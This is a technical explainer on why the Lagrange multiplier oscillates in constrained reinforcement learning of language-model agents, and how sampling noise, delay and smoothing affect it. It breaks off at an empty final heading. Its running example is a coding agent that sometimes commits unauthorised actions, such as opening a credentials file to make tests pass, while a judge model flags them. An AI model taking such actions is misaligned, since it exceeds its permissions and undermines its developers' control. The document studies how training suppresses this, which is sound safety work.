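# Lagrange multiplier instability in constrained reinforcement learning of language-model agents

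## The cost limit and the multiplier that enforces it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers apply it to language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads a task, calls tools such as a shell or a browser, reads the results and continues until it finishes or gives up. One score is often not enough, because a developer wants an agent to complete its tasks and stay within its permissions, and an agent can sometimes complete more tasks by ignoring its permissions.

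Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward, which measures success at the task, while keeping a separate cost, which measures unwanted behaviour, under a limit set by the developer. The usual way to enforce the limit is with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of cost. The training algorithm raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. Since λ shapes the agent's behaviour and that behaviour in turn changes λ, the two form a feedback loop that can be unstable. λ may swing, drift or stick at its maximum, and the agent's behaviour then moves between unsafe and over-cautious.

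### A coding agent with a budget for violations

For example, a coding agent might work on a software repository with a shell and a test runner. An episode (many papers say "rollout") is one complete attempt at a task, including all model turns and tool calls. The reward is 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail. A second language model, the judge, then reads the transcript and assigns a cost of 1 if it finds an unauthorised action anywhere in the episode, such as opening a credentials file the task did not call for, and 0 otherwise. The developer sets the cost limit, d, at 0.05.

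Because each cost is 0 or 1, the average cost is the fraction of episodes with a violation, and the limit allows one such episode in twenty. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) uses costs of this form so that the threshold is a rate of behaviour, which a designer can choose directly. An episode with ten violations has the same cost as an episode with one, and an agent that commits a violation in 4 per cent of its episodes fully satisfies the limit.

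### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version, which is the formal setting here, adds a cost and a cost limit. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. For the coding agent, the policy is the language model, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the state is the transcript so far. This fit is loose because, as Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the model reads text and tool outputs but not the hidden structure of the problem, and must use its context window as its memory.

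Write J_R(π) for the average reward per episode under a policy and J_C(π) for the average cost. The problem is then:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose we fix the policy and then choose λ to minimise L. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, L is smallest when the second term is zero, which leaves the plain reward. The policy that maximises this minimum is therefore the best policy within the limit. Training reverses the order by fixing λ, improving the policy, and then adjusting λ. The theory below covers whether this reversal changes the result.

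For a fixed λ, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the score R − λC for each episode, where R is the episode's reward and C its cost. The term λd is the same for every episode, so it can be left out. The method's main attraction is that any existing reinforcement learning algorithm can take the policy step. Girgis and colleagues list earlier language-model work that used this method, including Safe RLHF by Dai and colleagues, which rewarded helpfulness and treated harm as the cost.

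For the coding agent, λ is the amount a violation subtracts from the score. At λ = 0.6, a clean success scores 1, a success with a violation 0.4, a clean failure 0 and a failure with a violation −0.6. The agent still gains from a violation that turns a failure into a success. Once λ exceeds 1, a success with a violation scores below a clean failure, so the agent does better to abandon the task than violate the constraint to complete it.

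At a solution, either λ is zero or the cost is exactly at the limit. If the cost were below the limit and λ were positive, lowering λ would reduce L, so this could not be a solution. When λ is zero, the limit does not bind, and the agent would stay under 0.05 without a penalty. When the limit does bind, λ is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit is loosened. If λ = 2, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would let the agent solve about two more tasks in every hundred. On a plot of the best achievable reward against the permitted cost, λ is the slope of the curve, which is called the frontier. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, traced such frontiers for eight simulated control tasks by training with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. The slope varied between tasks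 and along the frontier of a single task, so a multiplier that suits one limit can be wrong for another.

### Dual ascent, and three updates in numbers

Since nobody knows the right price in advance, the algorithm searches for it. One update of training consists of collecting a batch of episodes, changing the policy and changing the multiplier. The last of these steps follows the rule of dual ascent:

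λ ← max(0, λ + K_I × (measured cost − d))

The measured cost is the batch average of the costs that the judge assigned. It stands in for J_C, which the algorithm cannot observe. The step size K_I sets how far λ moves per unit of excess cost, and the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that engineers call this rule integral control, which is what the subscript I stands for. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus K_I times the sum of all past excesses.

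In this invented example, each batch has 200 episodes, K_I = 2, and the multiplier has already reached 1.00. The arithmetic follows the update rule.

| Update | λ during the policy step | Episodes flagged | Measured cost | Excess over 0.05 | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 22 of 200 | 0.11 | +0.06 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 14 of 200 | 0.07 | +0.02 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 6 of 200 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 1.12 |

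In update 2 the cost is already falling, but the multiplier keeps rising because the update rule responds to the cost's current level, not to whether it is rising or falling. After update 3 the agent oversteps in only 3 per cent of episodes, yet the multiplier is higher than it was when the rate was 11 per cent. Only a run of batches below the limit can bring the accumulated total back down, and this lag starts the oscillation.

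### The policy step

Most algorithms for the policy step are policy-gradient methods. They make an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The advantage is an estimate of how much better the episode went after that action than expected beforehand. In the constrained case, each action has a reward advantage, A_R, and a cost advantage, A_C, which the algorithm can combine as A_R − λA_C. The multiplier λ affects the language model only through this combined advantage.

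Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, calculates advantages using a learned value function, a second network that predicts the reward still to come from a given point. To limit the size of each change, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and clip it, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the ratio beyond that range brings no further gain in the objective. Clipping makes it workable to reuse each batch for several passes. On seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint. The constrained variant, PPO-Lag, adds another value network for the cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) is a recent example, with a learned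 cost instead of a hand-written one, as in the coding agent's case.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value network, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in its main experiment), subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token of that answer. Suppose the coding agent attempts one task four times at λ = 1.12 and produces two clean successes, one success with a violation and one clean failure. If the trainer combines reward and cost before standardising, the scores are 1, 1, −0.12 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.00, 1.00, −1.11 and −0.88. The update then makes every token of the third episode less likely, including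 the tokens of good code.

### What the theorems guarantee

For any fixed λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least the reward of the best policy within the limit, because such a policy incurs no net penalty. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes this upper bound. The duality gap is any difference that remains between the minimized bound and the best policy's reward. Convex problems have no gap under mild conditions, but constrained reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy, and a gap would mean that dual ascent was solving a different problem from the one the developer posed.

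Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limit (Slater's condition). Their proof shows that a single policy can match the average reward and cost of any mixture of policies. For example, suppose one agent solves 80 per cent of tasks and oversteps in 10 per cent of episodes, while another solves 50 per cent and never oversteps. Choosing between them by coin toss before each episode would solve 65 per cent of tasks and overstep in 5 per cent of episodes. A single policy can achieve the same result because rewards and costs depend linearly on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action, and the set of achievable frequencies is convex. The frontier of reward against permitted cost is therefore concave, and every point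 on it has a corresponding multiplier. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multiplier, a constrained problem is no harder than an unconstrained one.

The theorem equates two optimal values, but it does not guarantee that a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier also meets the cost limit. In the same example, if the two agents and their blends are the only choices, the frontier has slope 3 and the optimal multiplier is 3. At that multiplier, the bold agent, the timid agent and their blends all give the Lagrangian the same value, 0.65. At 2.9 the bold agent alone maximizes it, and at 3.1 the timid agent alone does.

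Paternain and colleagues also analysed dual ascent (they call it dual descent, since it lowers the dual bound). If every policy step comes within δ of the best possible Lagrangian value, the dual bound comes near the true optimum after a finite number of updates, with an error that depends on δ and the multiplier step size. With the coding agent's K_I = 2, their formula allows an error of about 0.9 from the step size alone, on a reward that runs from 0 to 1. Cutting K_I to 0.02 shrinks that term to 0.009. But if λ has to rise from 0 to 3 and the developer accepts a further error of 0.01, the bound on the number of updates becomes 22,500, each with a nearly complete optimisation of the policy. These are worst-case figures, and real runs may do far better, but they offer little reassurance to anyone with a fixed training budget. In their test, a small grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge,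 the gap effectively vanished when they solved each policy step exactly. When they used a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and settled only near zero.

Other proofs require the policy to change much faster than the multiplier, instead of requiring a nearly complete policy step. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, analysed an algorithm that, according to Spoor and colleagues, updates the policy and its value function on a faster timescale than the multiplier. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the conditions for neural-network policies. Both step sizes shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sums are infinite but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite, and the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's also goes to zero. The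 multiplier then changes slowly enough that the policy has almost finished adapting to it at each update. Under these conditions, and with bounded noise, the policy and multiplier converge to a local fixed point. This point is guaranteed to meet the cost limit only under the further assumption that every local minimum of the cost meets it.

A finite language-model run satisfies few of these conditions. *DeepSeekMath* makes one policy update after each round of sampling, which is far from a completed optimisation. Step sizes that obey the rules separate slowly. If the multiplier's step falls as 1/k and the policy's as 1/k^0.6, where k counts updates, the ratio of the multiplier's step to the policy's is still 0.12 after 200 updates. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes convergence as holding in the limit of infinite data. The theorems also take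 the cost as given, but the coding agent's cost comes from a judge that makes mistakes. If that judge wrongly flagged 6 per cent of episodes whatever the agent did, no policy could meet the measured limit, Slater's condition would fail, and λ would rise throughout training.

Limited expressiveness is perhaps a smaller worry. Paternain and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible network adds only a small gap, but they caution that many policies in the literature are not that flexible, because the network outputs only the mean and sometimes the variance of a distribution. This caution applies less to a language model, which outputs a full probability distribution over the next token. But their bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that discounts each later step. It becomes useless as γ approaches 1, which is the natural setting when a violation late in a long episode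 matters as much as an early one.

The convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, and this is the hardest condition to meet. Stooke and colleagues note that with a slow multiplier, the policy may break the limit through many updates before the penalty takes full effect. When each update requires hundreds of long, expensive episodes, a developer has good reason to raise K_I to bring the cost down sooner, but doing so gives up the separation of speeds that the proofs assume.

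## Why the multiplier oscillates and the cost overshoots

### The multiplier as a running total

A heater under integral control sets its power in proportion to the sum of all past shortfalls in temperature. The sum grows while the room is too cold, so the heater's power peaks just as the room reaches its target. The room then overheats, and it has to stay too hot for a while before the sum comes down again.

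Dual ascent makes λ a running total of the cost's deviation from the limit d, so λ peaks only when the cost falls back to d. While λ is still high, the policy keeps reducing violations further than the limit requires and loses some of the task success that came with them. λ then falls, but because it starts from its peak, the cost keeps dropping until λ is low enough for the reward to push violations up again. λ is at its lowest when the cost climbs back past d, so the cost overshoots again.

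λ moves fastest when the cost is farthest from the limit and stands still when the cost crosses it, so it trails the cost by about a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues recorded this lag of 90 degrees in a run with a simulated four-legged robot, whose cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. They call it characteristic of badly tuned integral controllers.

The multiplier can oscillate even without a noisy cost or reinforcement learning. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Each point contributes one constraint, which is an exact function of the classifier's weights, and specialised solvers can find the right multipliers directly. Plain gradient ascent on the multipliers still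 oscillated. Small step sizes avoided divergence but did not reach the right values within 5,000 iterations, and large ones made the oscillation worse. Momentum and Adam, two standard ways to speed up training, also failed. Positive momentum carries past increases forward, so it raises the multiplier most strongly when the violation is already shrinking.

In another experiment by Sohrabi and colleagues, the overshoot remained at the end of training. They limited each layer of an image classifier to 30 per cent of its full density, but gradient ascent left the layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below that limit, so the classifier lost capacity that the constraint allowed.

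### Platt and Barr's oscillator

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, explained the swings with an equation from mechanics. They considered the general problem of minimising f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. For the coding agent, x is the set of policy parameters, f is the average reward with its sign reversed, and g is the excess cost, J_C − d. (When the limit binds, the inequality behaves like an equality.) Training moves x downhill on the Lagrangian and λ uphill, here in continuous time, with a dot for the rate of change:

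ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

The constant α is the speed of the multiplier and plays the part of K_I. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second for λ̇ removes the multiplier's own motion and leaves one equation for the policy, which Stooke and colleagues write as:

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This equation describes a mass on a spring with friction. The first term, ẍ, is inertia. Gradient descent alone has no inertia, but the policy acquires it here because λ accumulates past violations. The last term, αg∇g, is the spring force, which pulls the policy back towards the limit and grows with the violation and with α. The middle term is friction, and its strength depends on the damping matrix A. This matrix contains the second derivatives of the Lagrangian, which measure how sharply the penalised objective curves around the current policy. Making the multiplier faster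 by raising α stiffens the spring without adding friction.

Platt and Barr then track the system's energy, the sum of its kinetic energy, ½|ẋ|², and the energy stored in the spring, ½αg², which changes at the rate −ẋᵀAẋ. If A is positive definite, meaning that the objective curves upwards in every direction, any movement reduces the energy and the system settles on the constraint, provided the policy and the multiplier remain bounded. When they scaled the constraint up, the state showed damped oscillations around it, and further scaling made these faster and longer-lasting. In a decoding problem with a linear objective, the oscillations did not die out.

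A neural network is not guaranteed to supply the friction. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that A may not be positive definite even at a true solution of the constrained problem, and the plain method may then be unable to settle there.

Constrained reinforcement learning also has a linear structure. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, note that the problem becomes a linear program when its variables are the frequencies of states and actions. The zero-gap proof by Paternain and colleagues relies on the same variables. This linearity makes the Lagrangian method correct in principle, but it also removes damping, because reward and cost have no curvature in these variables and A is zero. Actual training adjusts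 network weights, where curvature exists but can have either sign. Much language-model training also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, which adds curvature of the helpful sign, at least in the space of output distributions.

### A model with two numbers

A much smaller model gives the size and length of the swings. Let c be the agent's violation rate near the limit, and suppose that each update changes c and λ as follows, both from their old values:

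c ← c + η(ρ − κc − λ)

λ ← λ + K_I(c − d)

Here η is the step size of the policy and ρ is the reward that the agent gains per unit of cost when it starts to commit violations. This gain falls at a rate κ as violations become more common, so ρ − κc is the slope of the frontier of reward against permitted cost, and κ is the frontier's curvature. The first rule raises c as long as a further violation adds more reward than λ subtracts. Both c and λ stay constant when c = d and λ = ρ − κd, which is the correct multiplier, λ*.

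Write x for c − d and y for λ − λ*. The rules become:

x ← (1 − ηκ)x − ηy

y ← y + K_I x

The solutions are combinations of powers zᵏ, where k counts updates and z satisfies:

z² − (2 − ηκ)z + (1 − ηκ + ηK_I) = 0

z = 1 − ηκ/2 ± ½√(η²κ² − 4ηK_I)

The expression under the root is negative when K_I exceeds ηκ²/4. Then z is a complex number, and the cost and the multiplier oscillate. Each update multiplies the size of the swing by |z| = √(1 − η(κ − K_I)). The swing shrinks if K_I is below κ and grows without end if K_I is above κ. For η = 0.1 and κ = 1, the formulas give:

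| K_I | Length of one full swing | Size of the swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 or less | no oscillation | – |
| 0.1 | 69 updates | halves in 15 updates |
| 0.5 | 28 updates | halves in 27 updates |
| 0.9 | 21 updates | halves in 138 updates |
| 1.0 | 20 updates | stays constant |
| 2.0 | 14 updates | doubles in 15 updates |

At K_I = 0.1, the swing shrinks by about 96 per cent in one cycle, so only one overshoot would be visible. At 0.5, each swing is about half as large as the one before. At 0.9, the swing is still more than a third of its original size after 200 updates, or nearly ten cycles.

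Most runs start with λ far from its equilibrium value, the value that holds the cost at the limit. In a run with ρ = 0.30, an agent without a penalty would violate its permissions in 30 per cent of episodes. With d = 0.05 and K_I = 0.5 as before, the equilibrium value is 0.25, and λ starts at zero. It reaches 0.25 after two updates, but the cost is still 0.29, so λ keeps rising. By the time the cost falls to the limit at update 8, λ is 0.71, nearly three times its equilibrium value. There are then no violations from update 10 to update 26, because λ falls much more slowly than it rose. The cost cannot go below zero, so it can be at most 0.05 below the limit, and λ can fall by at most 0.025 per update, whereas it rose by up to 0.125. A low limit therefore produces short bursts of violations and long spells of excessive caution. The cost rises above the limit again at update 34, peaks at 0.085,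 and does not stay within 0.01 of the limit until about update 85.

In a run of 300 updates, that is more than a quarter of training. A slow multiplier does not shorten this time. With K_I = 0.025 nothing oscillates, but the cost takes about 100 updates to come within 0.01 of the limit and stays above the limit throughout. Since λ must rise by 0.25 and gains 0.025 per unit of excess, the excesses must add up to 10. With batches of 200 episodes, that means 2,000 violating episodes beyond the allowance, compared with about 280 before the cost first reaches the limit at K_I = 0.5.

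These calculations also assume that the correct multiplier, λ*, stays constant. Stooke and colleagues observe that the upward pressure on cost can change as an agent learns to earn more reward. If a coding agent discovers halfway through training that a credentials file makes some tasks easy, ρ rises, λ* rises with it, and a new oscillation begins. A loop that needs 85 updates to settle may therefore not settle before the run ends.

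A developer cannot use the table to choose K_I, because nobody knows η and κ in advance for a real agent. κ also depends on the cost limit, since the frontier curves more in some places than in others. Spoor and colleagues found that no rule for updating the multiplier was consistently best across cost limits. Where the frontier is straight, κ is zero and the model diverges for every positive K_I.

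*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) works through this undamped case. Its example has a bilinear objective (linear in the policy variable and in the multiplier) and updates both variables from their previous values. Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), where α is now the common step size and σ measures how strongly the two variables affect each other. If ασ = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5 per cent per update and is 2.7 times as large after 200 updates. In a real run, the growth stops when the cost or the multiplier reaches the edge of its range, but a lasting cycle can remain.

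The order of the two steps greatly affects stability. If the trainer alternates them, first updating λ from the latest batch and then using the new λ in the policy step, |z| in the two-number model becomes √(1 − ηκ), which does not depend on K_I. With the values above, an oscillation halves every 13 updates, and the model diverges only when K_I exceeds 38. Sohrabi and colleagues cite a proof that, for bilinear problems, alternating updates stay bounded while simultaneous ones diverge. Either order needs only one measurement of the cost, but alternating needs a fresh one, and delay reduces its advantage. Alternating updates can still oscillate, as they did with the support vector machine.

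### What a faster multiplier did in Safety Gym

Results from Stooke and colleagues seem to show the opposite of the table. They trained PPO agents in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals across a floor with hazards, and varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. On a task with a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, a larger K_I made the cost swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The return, or total reward per episode, fell at the largest values of K_I.

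The two results are consistent once the swings in the cost and in the multiplier are measured separately. In the two-number model, the swing in λ is √(K_I/η) times as large as the swing in the cost, whether the trainer updates λ or the policy first. A hundredfold increase in K_I therefore makes λ swing ten times as far for the same movement in cost. A larger K_I also means that less excess cost is needed to change λ by a given amount. Suppose the value of λ needed to hold the cost at its limit suddenly rises by 0.1, and the trainer updates λ before the policy, as Stooke and colleagues do. With K_I = 0.5, the cost rises to 0.034 above its limit, and λ then overshoots its new target by 0.048. With K_I = 5, the cost rises only 0.014 above the limit, which would look like an improvement on a chart of the cost alone, but λ overshoots by 0.084, almost as much as the whole change it had to make.

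Stooke and colleagues compared the multiplier λ at K_I = 0.001 and K_I = 0.1 in a harder task with a cost limit of 200. They plotted u = λ/(1 + λ), the share of the policy update that goes to reducing cost; the rest, 1 − u, goes to reward. During the first 500 updates at the higher setting, u jumped back and forth between its extremes, so the agent was in effect trained to ignore hazards in one update and its goal in another. The cost stayed close to the limit because each burst of one kind of training soon cancelled the other, but the final returns were lower, apparently because of the fluctuating control, in the judgement of Stooke and colleagues. When they added a term proportional to the current excess over the cost limit, λ held fairly steady and the agent could learn from its reward in every update.

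The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same dilemma, in which a multiplier that reacts too slowly permits violations and one that reacts too strongly makes the policy over-cautious. The Safety Gym runs suggest that a fast multiplier can also do harm even when the average cost looks right, because the policy learns little from a penalty that keeps rising and falling.

The values of K_I do not carry over to the coding agent. Costs in Safety Gym run to tens or hundreds per episode, so a K_I of 0.1 changes the multiplier far more per update there than it would with a cost of 0 or 1. The Safety Gym runs were also longer. At 13,312 simulated steps per update, 40 million steps amount to about 3,000 updates, roughly ten times as many as in a language-model run with a few hundred. A slow oscillation that completes several cycles in Safety Gym may not complete one in a language-model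 run, and the final agent will depend on where in the cycle training stops.

### Why a good average can hide a bad final policy

Many convergence theorems concern the average cost and reward over all updates, or a mixture of all the policies that training passed through. For the cost, dual ascent makes this kind of guarantee easy to obtain. Adding up the multiplier's update rule over T updates shows that the average excess cost is at most:

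(final λ − initial λ) / (K_I × T)

If λ goes from 0 to 0.25 in 300 updates with K_I = 0.5, the average cost is no more than 0.002 above the limit. This bound requires only that λ did not grow without limit, so it holds whether the agent violated its permissions in a steady 5 per cent of episodes or alternated between 0 and 10 per cent.

A developer could in principle deploy the mixture by storing every version of the policy and drawing one at random for each episode. The rate of violations would then match the average, although some users would get an agent that violates the constraint often and others would get an overly cautious one. Storing and serving hundreds of versions of a large language model is impractical, and averaging their weights into one model is a different operation that these theorems do not cover. As Li and colleagues point out, developers normally deploy the last version.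 A single policy could match the mixture, but dual ascent does not necessarily produce it.

Ding and colleagues object to guarantees about averages because averages hide oscillating and overshooting policies. They are equally critical of guarantees that hold only in the limit of endless training, since these allow overshoot at any finite time. They prove the stronger result that the last policy itself approaches the solution at a known rate. Their proofs apply to modified algorithms, one of which uses optimistic updates.

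More simply, developers can evaluate several saved versions and deploy the best one that meets the limit. This can work even when the cost oscillates, since it crosses the limit twice in each cycle. But a version saved at a crossing has just been trained with the wrong multiplier, and the low returns in Safety Gym suggest that this can hurt task performance. The evaluation also has to be large enough to distinguish a violation rate of 5 per cent from one of 8 per cent.

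The cost can end training within its limit after exceeding it in many updates along the way. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained PPO-Lag on simulated walking robots with a cost limit of 25. The final costs averaged 22.5 for a four-legged robot called Ant and 13.5 for a two-legged one called Walker2d. When they repeated the runs to log every update, the cost was over the limit in 38.7 per cent of updates on Ant and 41.7 per cent on Walker2d. It crossed the limit in 5.2 per cent of updates on Ant and 9.0 per cent on Walker2d. If those crossings were evenly spaced, a full swing above and below the limit would take about 38 updates on Ant and 22 on Walker2d.

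Judging by the same logs, a steady multiplier is not a good sign in itself. On Ant, PPO-Lag changed λ by an average of 0.0075 per update. The alternative that Yu and colleagues propose changed it by 0.0865, more than ten times as much, but was over the limit in only 6.7 per cent of updates. Large changes in λ may therefore do little harm if they come at the right time, and small ones can sustain an oscillation if they come a quarter of a cycle late.

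### The all-or-nothing response

One might hope to avoid the lag by calculating the best multiplier for the current policy after each batch, instead of creeping towards it in steps. Yu and colleagues explain why this fails. For a fixed policy with cost c, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, so its minimum lies at one end of the permitted range:

- if c < d, the best λ is 0
- if c = d, every λ is equally good
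- if c > d, the best λ is the largest value allowed, λ_max

With a maximum multiplier of 10, an agent with a violation rate of 4.9 per cent would face no penalty, and one with 5.1 per cent would lose 10 points of reward per violation. This jump occurs even when the cost c is known exactly. The right multiplier usually lies between 0 and 10, but the current cost doesn't indicate where. Dual ascent can find it only by accumulating evidence over many updates, so it reacts late.

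The step size K_I determines how closely dual ascent resembles this switch. If K_I is very large and the trainer keeps λ between 0 and λ_max, almost any excess over the cost limit sends λ to λ_max, and almost any shortfall sends it to 0. The abrupt control that Stooke and colleagues saw at K_I = 0.1 is close to this behaviour. If K_I is small, each update moves λ only slightly toward the value the switch would set, and the oscillation comes from the interaction between λ and the policy, as in the two-number model.

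Some trainers deliberately reset a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint has some slack. Sohrabi and colleagues tested this method, called dual restarts. In the layer-density experiment, it prevented the overshoot and left every layer within 1.2 percentage points of the target, though slightly in violation. It did badly on the support vector machine because some of the constraints there hold exactly at the solution and need a positive multiplier to stay satisfied. A binding limit on the coding agent's violations also needs a positive multiplier, because with λ at zero, training would push the agent back over the limit.

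The policy can respond just as abruptly to λ. On the straight frontier of the earlier example, the best policy switches from the bold agent to the timid one at λ = 3. If the policy and λ were each always set to the best response to the other, the bold agent would drive λ to its maximum, the policy would switch to the timid agent, λ would fall back to zero, and the cycle would repeat without reaching the solution. Updating both in small steps makes these jumps smaller, but the resulting oscillations die out only if the objective has curvature or the update rule is changed.

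## Sampling error, delay and bias in the measured cost

In the two-number model, every multiplier update used the agent's exact violation rate. A real trainer has only the measured cost, which is estimated from a limited number of episodes, often describes an older version of the policy, and depends on a judge that makes mistakes. Sampling error makes λ fluctuate randomly, delay reduces the loop's damping, and bias changes the violation rate at which the loop settles.

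### Sampling error and rare violations

If an agent violates its permissions with probability p in each episode, the measured rate in a batch of n independent episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true rate of 5 per cent, 32 episodes give a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, and 19 per cent of such batches contain no violation (0.95³² = 0.19). With 256 episodes, the standard error is 1.4 points and almost no batch is free of violations.

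Small batches also make the measured cost coarse. In a batch of 32 episodes, one violation gives a cost of 3.1 per cent and two give 6.3 per cent. The measured cost can never equal the 5 per cent limit, so λ changes at every update even if the agent's true violation rate is exactly 5 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, about one batch in six still contains at most one violation, and λ then falls when it should rise.

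Stricter limits require far more episodes to measure the cost with the same relative precision. Estimating a rate with a standard error of one fifth of its value takes about 475 episodes if the rate is 5 per cent and about 5,000 if it is 0.5 per cent. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training agents on software tasks that last hours, and reports an average of 1.93 hours per episode for a model with 122 billion parameters. At that length, a single estimate of the cost from 5,000 episodes takes about 9,600 hours of agent time.

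Episodes in a batch are rarely independent either. Each update in the same experiment used 512 episodes, made up of 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks. Agents are more likely to overstep on some tasks than on others, so attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them were 0.2, the variance of the batch average would be 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4 times as large, and the 512 episodes would give an estimate only as precise as one from 128 independent episodes. GRPO needs several attempts per task, so this loss of precision is hard to avoid.

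Using several constraints can leave fewer episodes for estimating each one. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to stay within a stated budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. Two of their reward schemes learn a separate multiplier for each budget size, because under a single pooled constraint an agent could exceed small budgets and offset the excess by staying under large ones. Each multiplier therefore depends only on the episodes assigned its budget. If 200 episodes were spread evenly over five budgets, the standard error at a 5 per cent violation rate would be 3.4 percentage points for each budget, compared with 1.5 for the whole batch. This sampling error remains even though each episode's cost is counted exactly.

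### How the noise accumulates in λ

Every batch adds its sampling error, multiplied by K_I, to λ. If the policy did not react, λ would follow a random walk. With K_I = 0.5 and 32 episodes per batch, the standard deviation of λ after 100 updates would be 0.5 × 0.039 × √100 = 0.19, compared with a correct multiplier of 0.25 in the earlier example.

The policy does react, and this keeps the wandering within bounds. Adding a random error to the measured cost in the two-number model, with a policy step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1 as before, gives the long-run spread:

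| Episodes per batch | K_I | Standard deviation of λ | Standard deviation of the true violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 2.7 points |
| 32 | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.9 points |
| 256 | 0.5 | 0.023 | 1.0 points |
| 256 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.3 points |

The last column shows how much sampling error alone moves the agent's true violation rate. With 32 episodes and K_I = 0.5, it moves by 2.7 points around a limit of 5. Each error sets off a small oscillation at the loop's natural period of about 28 updates, and new errors arrive before the earlier oscillations die out. A developer may therefore see cycles throughout training in a loop that would settle if the measured cost were exact.

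A smaller K_I is the cheapest protection against noise, but it leaves the agent over the limit for longer.

### What a moving average buys

Another common response is to smooth the measured cost before the multiplier uses it. An exponential moving average, m, mixes each new batch with the previous average:

m ← (1 − β)m + β × (measured cost)

With β = 0.3 and a steady policy, the standard error of m is 42 per cent of that of a single batch, equivalent to averaging between five and six batches. With 32 episodes per batch, the error falls from 3.9 to 1.6 points, but the data in m are on average 2.3 updates older than the newest batch.

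Dual ascent gains little from smoothing, because it already sums its input. A sampling error enters the moving average m with weight β, then β(1 − β) at the next update, and so on. These weights add up to 1, so the whole error still reaches λ, but over several updates instead of one. In the two-number model at K_I = 0.1, smoothing more than halves the typical change in λ per update, but it makes the overall fluctuations in λ about 5 per cent larger, because the older data reduce the damping. At K_I = 0.5, the same moving average makes a stable loop unstable, with swings that double every 60 updates. If the trainer updates λ before the policy, the loop stays stable, but its swings take about 135 updates to halve instead of 13.

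Smoothing is more useful for quantities that depend directly on the latest reading, such as the proportional and derivative terms of PID control. It also makes training curves easier to read, but it can make them look steadier than the signal that drives the multiplier. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with PPO-Lag. On their racing track, each update collected 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the multiplier depended on the average cost of those episodes. Their reported training cost averages the last 100 episodes, or about five updates.

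### Updating λ after a single episode

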